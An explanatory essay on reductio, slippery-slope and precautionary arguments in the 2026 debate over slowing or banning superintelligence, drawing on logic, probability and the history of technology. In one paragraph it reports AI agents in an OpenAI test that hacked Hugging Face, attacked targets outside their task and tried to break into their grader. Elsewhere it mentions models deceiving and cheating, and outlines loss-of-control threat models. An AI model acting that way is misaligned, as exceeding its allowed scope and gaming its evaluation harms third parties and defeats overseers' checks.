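# Reductio and slippery slope arguments about AI risk, and whether they can justify rejecting a technology

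## The dispute over AI risk and the arguments used in it

The dispute over AI risk is about whether artificial intelligence could do so much harm that people ought to slow its development or refuse to build some forms of it. For years, it was confined to a small circle of philosophers, computer scientists and bloggers. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) dates an early wave of wider alarm to 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* ranked the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By September 2026 heads of government were arguing about it at the United Nations. According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration there that AI must stay under human control,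 while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

Much of the dispute follows a few patterns, which a short invented exchange can illustrate. A critic of restrictions on AI says that the argument for stopping AI would also have justified stopping electricity, and an advocate of the restrictions replies that the argument for building AI would justify taking any risk.

The critic's one sentence can be read as three different arguments. The first is a reductio ad absurdum, which rejects a claim because it leads to a contradiction or to something unacceptable. On this reading, the reasons against AI apply just as well to electricity in the 1880s, and stopping electricity would have been a terrible mistake, so something is wrong with the reasons. The second is a slippery slope argument, which opposes a first step on the ground that it will lead to, or commits us to, an unacceptable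 later one. The critic would then be warning that a society that halts AI for fear of what it might do will go on to halt the next useful invention. The third is an inference from the history of technology. Electricity killed people, but society learned to handle it and the gains were enormous, so AI will probably go the same way.

These arguments need different support, so it matters which one the critic means. The reductio depends on whether the reasons against AI also apply to electricity. The slippery slope depends on what governments tend to do after a first prohibition. The inference from history depends on whether AI resembles electricity in the respects that made electricity turn out well. The advocate's reply is also ambiguous. It works most naturally as a reductio (if a large benefit and a good record are enough to justify a risk, they would justify risking everyone's life), but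 it can also be a warning that a public that has accepted one such risk will accept the next more easily.

### What people fear and what they hope for

The fear that sets AI apart from most other technologies is loss of control. Developers train a modern AI system rather than programming its behaviour line by line. They adjust it until it does well on many examples and tasks, then test it. Training may leave the system with aims its developers did not intend, and a capable system might pursue those aims in ways nobody approved and resist attempts to correct it.

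In the summer of 2026, during a test run by OpenAI, a group of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the "grader" that was scoring them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

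Discussing the larger fears requires two terms, superintelligence and existential risk. Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from an American non-profit, uses the word in about this sense and notes that many leading AI companies openly aim to build such a system within the coming decade. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss could occur even if people survived, for example if machines, or a small group controlling them, permanently held all the power. Amodei's botnet would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because people could rebuild afterwards.

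The usual argument for AI risk is that people dominate other animals because they think and organise better, not because they are stronger, so a system that outdid people at both might come to dominate them. If its aims left no room for human beings, people would be unable to stop it. Some insiders think this is close. Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

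Sinha criticizes both the panic and the hype about AI, and blames vocabulary for much of both. A recent example is Trump's proposal at the United Nations that people say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Anyone who adopts that usage will take a call to ban superintelligence as a call to ban all AI, including chatbots and medical software, which the Future of Life Institute's petition does not ask for.

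The dispute also covers ordinary harms, which don't require superintelligence. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, the page of a campaign led by popular online video makers, lists scams, deepfakes, undermined elections, artists competing with copies of themselves, and children growing up with algorithms that no parent chose. Amodei adds economic disruption and the deliberate misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, though a severe enough bioterrorist attack would not be an ordinary harm. Many past technologies have enabled fraud, put people out of work or caused accidental deaths. History cannot include a case of human extinction, so it provides far more evidence about the ordinary harms than about the existential ones.

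The hopes for AI are as large as the fears, and often the same people hold both. Amodei thinks that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth, and he mentions a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The Future of Life Institute begins its petition by acknowledging that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. If these hopes are even partly right, a delay would lead to some deaths that AI could have prevented.

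### The main positions in late 2026

A Future of Life Institute petition with more than 71,000 signatures calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and strong public support for it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, was among the early signatories, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) urges governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of the House of Commons and the House of Lords have backed a bill to ban superintelligence, but the British government opposes it.

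Others want to slow development without stopping it, and Amodei is the best-known of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. But he argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed when Amodei first called for this in September.

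Trump is the most powerful supporter of pressing ahead. He answered Amodei's call by telling reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that the people urging caution were raising things that will not happen, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that the industry should go as fast as it can, and he put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at 0%, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026).

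The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the way the other three camps frame the dispute. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI is a tool like electricity or the internet, that its effects will spread over decades, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, and expect AI's harms, such as inequality, to resemble those of earlier technologies.

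"Normal" in this sense does not mean harmless, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had to explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it does not mean mundane or predictable either. They argue from history, with some care, that past technological revolutions were slow and patchy and that institutions had time to adapt. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026) summed up their view as saying that there is a road map for this one. Amodei also draws on history and hopes AI will be the latest in "a long line of technological miracles", but he does not assume from that record that the danger will be dealt with.

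Narayanan and Amodei disagree partly about a question of fact. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the normal-technology view "unless and until" some break with the past occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which in turn helps to build the next. Amodei believes that this has begun and that it has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. Even if they agreed on that, they would still differ, because Narayanan also denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Evidence about self-improvement could nevertheless narrow their disagreement, which no reductio will settle.

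The four positions also fit the opening exchange imperfectly. Hardly anyone who holds them wants to stop all AI. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute and wants a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, also says that people can build controllable AI tools that cure diseases. So before the critic can show that "the case for stopping AI" would have stopped electricity, someone has to specify whose case it is and what it would stop. The advocate's reply about gambling with everyone's life has a similar problem, because Huang denies that there is a gamble. Huang also says that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products, as the Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports. The reply has more force against people who admit a serious risk and build anyway, such as Amodei, who answers that the odds are not fixed because the choices of those who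 build and govern AI change them.

### Refuting an argument and refuting its conclusion

A little logic is needed to judge such exchanges, and a bakery will do to explain it. Suppose someone reasons as follows:

- Every shop on the high street closes on Sundays.
- The bakery is a shop on the high street.
- So the bakery closes on Sundays.

The first two statements are the premises, or reasons, and the last is the conclusion. The argument is valid, which means that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. A valid argument can still have false premises. If its premises are true, the argument is also sound, and its conclusion is true. Words must keep the same meaning throughout an argument, so using "superintelligence" in two senses can make the argument invalid.

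Now suppose that the chemist on the high street opens on Sundays. The first premise is then false, so the argument is unsound, though still valid. The bakery may well be shut on Sundays anyway, and to find out, one would have to check the notice on its door. Refuting an argument shows that it fails to establish its conclusion, but showing that the conclusion is false takes evidence about the conclusion itself.

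Most arguments about AI are looser than this. If the first premise said that *most* shops on the high street close on Sundays, the argument would no longer be valid, since the bakery could be an exception, but it would still give a fair reason to expect the bakery to be closed. Inferences from history are of this type. They fall short of proof and should be judged by how strongly the past cases support the prediction.

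Huang has made both kinds of claim about AI within a few weeks. The earlier one, that apocalyptic predictions are not grounded in science, is about evidence, as Dina observes. If it is right, the people who make these predictions have not justified them. The later one, that the chance of the world ending by 2030 is 0%, is about the world, and the earlier claim does not support it. A lack of good evidence for a disaster is some evidence against it if people have looked hard and would have found signs of it. But to conclude that the chance is zero, Huang would need a further premise, such as that no system built before 2030 could end the world.

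Goertzel considers the thesis of Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "extremely incorrect", but he accepts that the risks are real and that developers are proceeding without adequate care. These positions are consistent, because weaker claims about a danger can be true even if the strongest one is false.

The same goes for the critic and the advocate. If the critic is right, one argument for stopping AI is bad, and if the advocate is right, one argument for building it is bad, but neither result settles whether AI is dangerous. Both can be right at once, which leaves the question of what to do about AI as open as before. Still, a person whose only reason for expecting the bakery to be shut was the rule about the high street should become less confident on hearing about the chemist, and someone whose whole case against AI would also have condemned electricity should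 reconsider it.

A bad argument can also become a good one when the facts it relies on change. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had, so nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Amodei compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models could deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, which made them worth studying, and Amodei was arguing for a slowdown.

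## What a reductio ad absurdum can prove

A reductio ad absurdum can permanently settle a question in mathematics, but it rarely does so in ethics or policy, where it usually ends in a conclusion people find unacceptable rather than in a contradiction.

The standard mathematical example is the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, which means that no fraction equals it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductio ad Absurdum*, an entry by Nicholas Rescher, tells the proof in its Greek form, as a fact about the diagonal of a square. In modern notation it runs as follows:

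- Suppose that √2 = n/m, where n and m are whole numbers with no common divisor (other than 1).
- Then n² = 2m², so n² is even. Only even numbers have even squares, so n is even.
- Write n as 2k. Then 4k² = 2m², so m² = 2k², and m is even as well.
- So 2 divides both n and m, although they have no common divisor.

Everything in the proof except the opening supposition is established arithmetic, so the supposition must be false. Nobody can keep the supposition by accepting the consequence, because two numbers cannot both have and lack a common divisor.

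Outside mathematics, people use the term more loosely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also counts arguments that end in an obvious falsehood, or merely in something implausible, as reductios. ICAR's *Absurd*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation from a French research laboratory, adds reduction to the undesirable. This last kind works against plans and rules but not against claims of fact. If closing an unsafe bridge would ruin a town's trade, that gives the town a reason to keep the bridge open but doesn't make the bridge safer.

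Nearly all the reductios in the AI debate are of the loose kind. They include the claim that the case against AI would also have justified rejecting electricity, and the philosopher John Danaher's argument that a certain way of fearing AI leads to paralysis.

### Three ways out

*One Man's Modus Ponens* is an online essay that collects arguments of this type, and one of its examples is about eating dogs. Some people condemn the practice on the ground that dogs are intelligent and can suffer. But pigs are intelligent and can suffer too, as *One Man’s Modus Ponens* points out. Spelled out, the difficulty is that the following three claims conflict:

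- It is wrong to kill and eat an animal as intelligent and as able to suffer as a dog.
- Pigs are as intelligent and as able to suffer as dogs.
- There is nothing wrong with killing and eating pigs.

The first claim is the principle under attack, the second links it to the consequence, and the third denies the consequence. Many people would accept each claim if asked about it separately. The argument proves only that at least one of them is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a chain in which A implies B, B implies C, C implies D, and D is false. A is then untenable only for someone who accepts the rest of the chain.

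A person who feels the conflict can give up the principle and conclude that there was never anything wrong with eating dogs. More often people narrow the principle, for example by saying that dogs have a special claim on us because we bred them as companions and taught them to trust us. That is a fair reply if the new condition explains why eating dogs seemed wrong to begin with. Adding "unless the animal is a pig" would also block the consequence, but it explains nothing, and a critic may reasonably ask what other exceptions will be added.

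Another way out is to deny that the consequence follows. Here that means disputing the comparison between pigs and dogs, which is a question for people who study animals. In other cases the facts are right but the reasoning is faulty. A contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *One man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens* coined "modus delens" for rejecting the reasoning that leads from the premises to the conclusion. The contributor recommends it against conspiracy theorists, who often start from unobjectionable premises and reach far-fetched conclusions.

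The remaining option is to accept the consequence, often called biting the bullet. Here that means giving up bacon. The person who does this is sometimes right, even though it tends to look like defeat in a debate. *One Man's Modus Ponens* quotes the philosopher Alex Rosenberg on an example from physics. In the 1930s Einstein argued that quantum mechanics implied "spooky action at a distance", which he considered an absurdity that discredited the theory. Decades later experiments vindicated quantum mechanics, and physicists now accept the effect, which they call entanglement.

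### Running the argument backwards

A vegetarian and a butcher can both use the argument about pigs. Suppose they agree that if the principle about dogs is true, then eating pigs is wrong. The vegetarian accepts the principle and infers that eating pigs is wrong, which is called modus ponens (if A then B; A; therefore B). The butcher thinks eating pigs is plainly not wrong and infers that the principle is false, which is called modus tollens (if A then B; not B; therefore not A).

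Both patterns are valid, and the philosopher Williamson (2022) observes in *One philosopher's modus ponens is another's modus tollens* that their logical form gives no reason to prefer either. "If A then B" is equivalent to "if not B then not A", so rewriting the shared premise that way turns each person's argument into the other's pattern. In Williamson's caricature of the 2020 American election campaign, everyone agreed that if Trump was to be believed, America was great again. Supporters concluded that America was great again, and opponents concluded that Trump was not to be believed.

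G. E. Moore made the reversal famous by using it against scepticism, the view that we know little or nothing about the world around us. Slides from De Anza College set out the version in his paper "Certainty". The sceptic argues that nobody can know they are standing up unless they also know they are not dreaming. Since Moore cannot know he is not dreaming, the sceptic concludes, he does not know he is standing up. Moore accepts the first premise but says that it "cuts both ways", because he could just as well start from knowing he is standing up and conclude that he knows he is not dreaming. He thinks the two arguments are equally good unless somebody has better reasons for one starting point than for the other.

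Many people who now call themselves Mooreans claim more than this. *Was Moore a Moorean?* (Baumann, 2009) shows that in "Certainty" Moore left open whether one can know that one is not dreaming, and that he later admitted to "bad mistakes" in the paper. The modern argument owes more to Moore's remark elsewhere that the existence of a pencil is more certain than the principles about knowledge from which Bertrand Russell argued. Baumann is not persuaded by that argument. Someone who denied that anything is right or wrong would hardly be persuaded by the reply that murder is wrong, so something is, and he sees no more reason for a sceptic about the external world to be persuaded by a pencil. But he concedes that a Moorean could turn this argument around too, and insist that the reply about murder is a good one.

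Susanna Rinard's *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* objects to the reversal on different grounds, disputing the assumption that common-sense claims are generally more plausible than philosophical ones. *One Man's Modus Ponens* defends the reversal but warns that it can license fanaticism, since anyone sure enough of a conclusion can use it to dismiss any evidence or argument against it. The essay's example is the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who compares a Christian facing biological evidence against the resurrection to an innocent person facing convincing evidence of a crime. The innocent person remembers not committing the crime and is entitled to trust that memory. But people with incompatible convictions can all make the same comparison.

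It matters whether the person who denies a consequence can give others a reason for denying it. Williamson doubts that an appeal to intuition is enough, because an opponent can report the opposite intuition. Williamson proposes looking for a starting point that agrees with ordinary standards of what is reasonable, which one could check with a questionnaire. For instance, nearly everyone thinks that someone who knows only that a coin is fair should be 50% confident of heads. If only one side starts from a standard like that, the burden of proof shifts to the other side. Williamson does not claim that this refutes anybody. This approach also helps little when both premises of an argument are contentious, as they are in many arguments about AI.

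### The same argument in probabilities

How a reductio should change someone's beliefs depends on how confident they were in each claim beforehand. The numbers in this example are invented. Let R be the principle about dogs and C the consequence that eating pigs is wrong, and assume for now that R entails C. Ruth has never connected the two. She gives R a probability of 0.7 and C a probability of 0.05, and treats them as independent. Owen also gives R 0.7, but he has had qualms about eating pork and gives C 0.4.

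There are four combinations of R and C, and each one's starting probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts. For Ruth, "R and not C" starts at 0.7 × 0.95, or 0.665. Because R entails C, this combination is impossible, so Ruth sets its probability to zero and scales up the other three until they add up to 1.

| Combination | Ruth before | Ruth after | Owen before | Owen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
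| R and C | 0.035 | 0.104 | 0.280 | 0.483 |
| R and not C | 0.665 | 0 | 0.420 | 0 |
| Not R, but C | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.120 | 0.207 |
| Neither | 0.285 | 0.851 | 0.180 | 0.310 |

Adding the rows in which R is true gives Ruth a probability of about 0.10 for R, and adding those in which C is true gives her about 0.15 for C. Owen ends with about 0.48 for R and 0.69 for C. For practical purposes, the argument has refuted the principle for Ruth. It has left Owen undecided about the principle but fairly sure that eating pigs is wrong. His views are consistent, because eating pigs could be wrong for a reason unrelated to dogs.

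In general, if R starts at probability r and C at probability c, then R ends at rc/(1 − r + rc) and C ends at c/(1 − r + rc). With r at 0.7, R stays above one half only if c is above about 0.43. Ruth and Owen both become less confident in R and more confident in C, but by different amounts. So the butcher who runs the argument backwards should also end up slightly less sure about pigs, unless he began with no doubt. These formulas assume that R and C start out independent. If Ruth had already partly noticed the connection, her starting probabilities would reflect it and she would have less to revise.

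The calculation so far treats the entailment as certain, but in most debates it is open to doubt. Here it depends on the claim that pigs are as intelligent and as able to suffer as dogs. Suppose Ruth gives that claim a probability of 0.8, independently of R and C. She now has to rule out only the case where R and the claim about pigs are true and C is false, which had a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.532. After rescaling, the probability of R is about 0.36 instead of 0.10, C is at about 0.11, and the claim about pigs has dropped to about 0.57. If she had given the claim only 0.5, R would have ended at about 0.55 and the claim at about 0.25. A doubtful step makes a reductio much weaker evidence against the principle, because much of the doubt falls on the step instead.

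When the alternative is extremely improbable, even a small doubt about a step in the argument can matter more than any other consideration. *One Man's Modus Ponens* gives the example of Derek Parfit, who took from cosmology the claim that fewer than one in a billion billion possible starting conditions would have produced a universe fit for life. Parfit reasoned that God's existence cannot be as improbable as that, so even atheists should think it more likely that God fine-tuned the universe than that it came about by coincidence. The critic William Flesch replied that it is far more likely still that the cosmologists made a mistake.

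### Proving too much

A critic can use the same method on reasoning instead of a claim. An argument proves too much if accepting its reasoning would also mean accepting something plainly false. *Proving Too Much* (2013), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, gives the example of someone who says that you can't be an atheist because nobody can disprove God's existence. By that reasoning, you can't disbelieve in Bigfoot either.

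The classic case is an exchange between two eleventh-century monks, in Gaunilo's *In Behalf of the Fool* and the reply by Anselm published with it. Anselm had used a reductio to try to prove that God exists. He defined God as the being than which nothing greater can be conceived. If God existed only in people's minds, we could conceive of something greater, a being that also exists in reality. That would contradict the definition. Gaunilo answered with a similar argument about a "lost island" richer and more delightful than any other land. Anyone can understand the description, so the island exists in the mind. If it did not also exist in reality, any real country would surpass it, and it would not be the most excellent island. Gaunilo thought it would be foolish to offer or accept this proof.

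Speaks (2005), in *Gaunilo's reply to Anselm*, compares the two proofs and finds the same steps in both. If they really are parallel, Anselm's proof fails, but the island example does not show which step is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments*, Bertrand Russell remarked that it is easier to be convinced that such proofs are no good than to say exactly what is wrong with them. A defender of Anselm has to find a difference between the two proofs. One suggestion is that the idea of a greatest possible island makes no sense, since any island could have another beach. Anselm's own reply was that the reasoning fits only a being that cannot be conceived not to exist.

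The charge of proving too much therefore depends on a comparison, and the comparison can be wrong. Readers of Slate Star Codex made this objection to Alexander. One added that the method can be unfair, because the right reply is often a fine distinction that an audience will mistake for an excuse. Another gave the example of arguing that slavery is wrong because some masters beat their slaves. This seems to prove too much, since some husbands beat their wives and few people conclude that marriage is wrong. A third reader repaired the argument by pointing out that a slave could not leave. Slavery was wrong all along, and its critics only needed to explain more exactly why to answer the objection about marriage.

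Ridicule can be mistaken for a reductio. "If that's true, I'm a monkey's uncle" is phrased like one, but nothing about monkeys or uncles follows from the claim, and the speaker is only expressing disbelief. Someone who answers a worry about AI by joking about murderous toasters is doing the same, unless they can show that the worry applies to toasters. In a straw man argument, the consequence may follow, but from a principle the opponent does not hold. An example is answering a call to ban superintelligence by listing the patients who would suffer without medical software.

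### Four questions for any reductio

1. Is this the opponent's principle? People usually give reasons for a particular case and leave the general principle unstated, so the critic has to supply one. The critic should be able to put it to the opponent, in words the opponent would accept, before drawing anything from it. If opponents disagree among themselves, a reductio may work against some of them and miss the rest.

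2. Does the consequence follow? There is nearly always a step between the principle and the consequence, often a factual comparison that nobody has stated. It needs stating, along with some idea of how certain it is. Ruth's case shows how much the verdict can depend on it.

3. Is the consequence unacceptable, or only unfamiliar? The mathematician Timothy Gowers, whom *One Man’s Modus Ponens* quotes, wrote two passages to show how similar these can look. In one, someone who believes that √2 is a fraction arrives at a whole number that is both even and odd, and declares such numbers "worthy of further study". In the other, someone who believes that every polynomial equation has a solution arrives at a number whose square is −1, which is neither positive nor negative nor zero. The even-and-odd number is impossible. The other is the imaginary number i, which mathematicians use every day. It conflicts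 only with a rule that holds for the numbers people knew before.

4. Would a narrower principle escape? The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a will that leaves a man's sister any three of his valuables and his daughter the rest. Read literally, it would let the sister take the house, the bank account and the family business, and leave the daughter with some costume jewellery. A judge can reject that reading without tearing up the will, because a narrower one may fit what the man wanted. The opponent in a debate may narrow a principle in the same way, so long as the new version has a reason behind it. The critic then has to find a consequence of the narrower principle that is just as bad.

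## Would the case against AI have condemned earlier technologies?

People who say that the case against AI would have stopped electricity often conflate two arguments. One is a reductio of the principle that every technology must wait until people are confident of its effects, which they say would have prevented anyone from ever building anything. The other generalises from experience, arguing that people who raised alarms about earlier technologies were wrong, so those raising them about AI probably are too. The reductio needs only one technology that the principle would have blocked and that nearly everyone is glad to have, but the generalisation needs a fair count of past alarms, which is much harder to get.

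### The charge of stagnation

The best-known target of the reductio is a sentence in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said developers should build powerful AI systems only once people are "confident that their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable". Two weeks later, Bloomberg Opinion's *An AI 'Pause' Would Be a Disaster for Innovation* (2023) called this "a formula for outright stagnation". It argued that nobody can be fully confident that a technology will have only positive effects, and that innovation has always proceeded by trial and error.

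With electricity as the example, the argument runs:

- Nobody should develop a technology until people are confident of its effects.
- In 1880 nobody could be confident of the effects of electricity.
- So in 1880 nobody should have developed electricity.

Almost everyone rejects the argument's conclusion. Since the argument is valid, those who do so but accept the second premise have to give up the first. However, the editors slightly changed the signatories' wording in the first premise, turning "confident" into "fully confident" and adding "only". Every medicine has side effects, so a rule that demanded only positive effects would forbid aspirin, while a rule that demanded good effects and manageable risks would not. The editors also left out the next sentence of the letter, which requires more confidence for systems with larger potential effects, and a later one in which the signatories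 say they don't want to pause AI development in general.

A critic can still rebuild the reductio from the letter's wording, though. Electricity changed nearly every part of daily life, so a rule that demands more confidence for larger effects would have been stricter on electricity than on a trivial gadget. A better standard would demand more confidence as the possible harm increases.

Some of the signatories' worries, such as machines flooding the world with propaganda and automating away all the jobs, also apply to older inventions. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* describes how Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe, appealed to the Doge of Venice against the printing press in the early 1470s, complaining that printers were flooding the market with indecent books and driving out scribes. In the 1810s the Luddites, many of them skilled English textile workers, smashed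 the machines that threatened their trade. If corrupting material and lost work are enough to justify holding back AI, they were also enough to justify holding back printing and mechanical looms. But the signatories also ask whether people should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and neither the press nor the loom raised that question. The reductio therefore seriously weakens a case against AI that rests on ordinary harms, but does much less to weaken one that rests on loss of control.

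The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence sets a different condition: governments should not lift the prohibition before there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably" (full text in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). It does not require confidence that the effects will be positive. It also has a narrower target, superintelligence rather than whatever comes after GPT-4.

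In other ways the newer call is stricter. It has no end date, and it requires a scientific consensus, which is harder to reach than the confidence of an unspecified "we". A signatory writing in Asia Times describes it as "a short, unequivocal call for a global ban", in contrast to the temporary pause of 2023. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, told the Future of Life Institute that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. These descriptions differ in practice only if someone can work out how to control such a system, because otherwise the safety requirement is a permanent ban.

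The 2025 conditions might have delayed electricity, since engineers in the 1880s could have agreed that people were able to switch off a generator, but perhaps not that the wiring was safe. The demand for public support might have blocked less than one would expect. Transformer puts the number of active Luddites in the low thousands, in a country where up to a million people worked in textiles, and most of the public stood to gain from cheaper cloth. However, the signatories propose these conditions for superintelligence, not for technologies in general. To make a reductio work, the critic has to show that whatever justifies the conditions for superintelligence would also justify them for electricity. The usual justification is some form of the precautionary principle.

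### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is the rule that governments may restrict an activity before anyone has proved that it does harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein collects many versions of it in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) and considers the weak ones modest. One weak version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes an excuse for doing nothing but does not require a ban. In the 1880s it would have supported rules about electrical insulation.

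Strong versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Under the United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982, an activity "should not proceed" if people do not fully understand its possible adverse effects. The Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of environmentalists issued in 1998, is not limited to serious or irreversible damage, and it makes the proponent of an activity bear the burden of proof. In Richard Stewart's classification, which Sunstein adopts, the strictest version prohibits any activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm unless its supporters show that it presents "no appreciable risk". Nobody could have shown that about electricity, so the stagnation reductio works against this version.

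Sunstein (2002) also argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. Long drug tests protect some patients from bad drugs but deprive others of good ones. A country that refuses nuclear power will probably burn more coal.

The most detailed example is about arsenic. The Clinton administration wanted to lower the permitted level in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10, at a cost of more than $200 million a year. The change might have saved over 100 lives a year, or as few as six. But expensive regulation can also cause deaths by making people poorer, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites, without endorsing, estimates that one person dies for every $7 million to $50 million of regulatory spending. By those estimates, the arsenic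 rule would cause between four and nearly 30 deaths a year. Higher water bills might also drive some households to private wells, which can contain more arsenic. A rule against taking any risk with people's health would therefore forbid both the old limit and the new one.

Someone who cared enough about safety could accept stagnation, but not the consequence Sunstein identifies, because nobody can obey a rule that forbids both acting and refraining. Sunstein's argument is therefore closer to a mathematical reductio than almost anything else in the AI debate. If the strong principle forbids building superintelligence because it might kill everyone, it also forbids banning superintelligence, because people might die of diseases that it would have cured. Supporters of a ban need some other reason for it.

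The strong precautionary principle forbids everything, but Sunstein thinks it seems to give clear advice because people apply it only to the risks they notice. They dislike losing what they have more than they regret missing a gain, and they overlook dull dangers when a vivid one is present. With AI, extinction is easier to picture than the death of a patient who needed a drug that nobody has invented. Sunstein concedes that people can also be shortsighted and too optimistic, and that the principle may sometimes correct for this.

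Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that Sunstein has misread the strong form. In Sachs's view, it shifts the burden of proof, so that firms have to study the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt, but it doesn't demand the elimination of all risk or ignore trade-offs. This reading avoids the paralysis, since a firm that does the work can go ahead. How much it would have delayed earlier technologies depends on the standard of proof. If Edison had needed to show that electricity carried no appreciable risk, New York would never have got electric light, but a requirement that the wiring pass reasonable tests might only have delayed it by a few years. Sunstein also notes in passing that "everything depends" on what those with the burden must show. For superintelligence, a great deal depends on what scientists would accept as showing that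 it is safe and controllable, which the 2025 statement leaves open.

### Harms that leave no second attempt

An advocate of the prohibition can also reply that the principle covers only harms that are global and irreversible and leave no chance to try again. Electricity could kill a lineman or burn down a theatre, but people could study each accident and improve the wiring.

The new conditions explain why trial and error was a good policy for electricity, so they are not just a way to exempt it. The Bloomberg editors were right that inventors learn from their mistakes, but that requires people to survive the mistakes. Suppose that a society tries 50 inventions and that each has a 2% chance of disaster (the numbers are invented). If people can recover from disasters, trial and error serves the society well, because it should expect about one disaster and keeps the other 49 inventions. If any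 disaster would be final, the same policy would probably destroy the society, because the society's chance of getting through all 50 inventions is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%.

Narrow versions of the precautionary principle are also older than the dispute over AI. The Rio Declaration already singled out serious or irreversible damage. In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein, the principle's best-known critic, proposes replacing it partly with a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the gravest risks. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrow version with climate change in mind. He imagined a choice between two options, where the first gets you either $100 or a bullet, the second gets you either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and you have no idea how likely any of these outcomes is. Most people would take the second option. Drawing on John Rawls, Gardiner thought such caution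 makes sense when three conditions hold: nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the extra gains from taking the risk matter little to the person choosing. He also required that the threat be realistic.

The last of the three conditions is the hardest to meet for AI. Many signatories of the 2025 statement think controllable AI tools can deliver most of the benefits without superintelligence. If they are right, a prohibition would give up little, and Gardiner's condition holds. Someone who thinks only superintelligence will cure most diseases will say the gains from it matter a great deal. So the two sides disagree partly about what ordinary AI tools can do, and not only about how cautious to be.

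The narrow principle should specify harms that would remove people's ability to correct the mistake, since those are the cases its advocate has in mind. Irreversibility alone is too broad a test, because every death is irreversible, including the death of a patient whom a delayed drug would have saved. The invention of printing was irreversible too. The botnet attack that Amodei fears would not qualify under the more specific wording, because people could recover from it.

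The narrow principle has embarrassing precedents too. Gardiner thought that genetically modified crops were a good case for it, and others have said the same about nuclear power. But people have grown modified crops for decades without a global catastrophe, and Sunstein warned that refusing them could lead to many deaths in poor countries, where cheaper and healthier food matters most. A critic can therefore repeat the reductio with modified crops in place of electricity. The principle's advocates can best answer by insisting on Gardiner's requirement of a realistic threat and arguing that the evidence about crops never met it, but they must then hold AI to the same standard.

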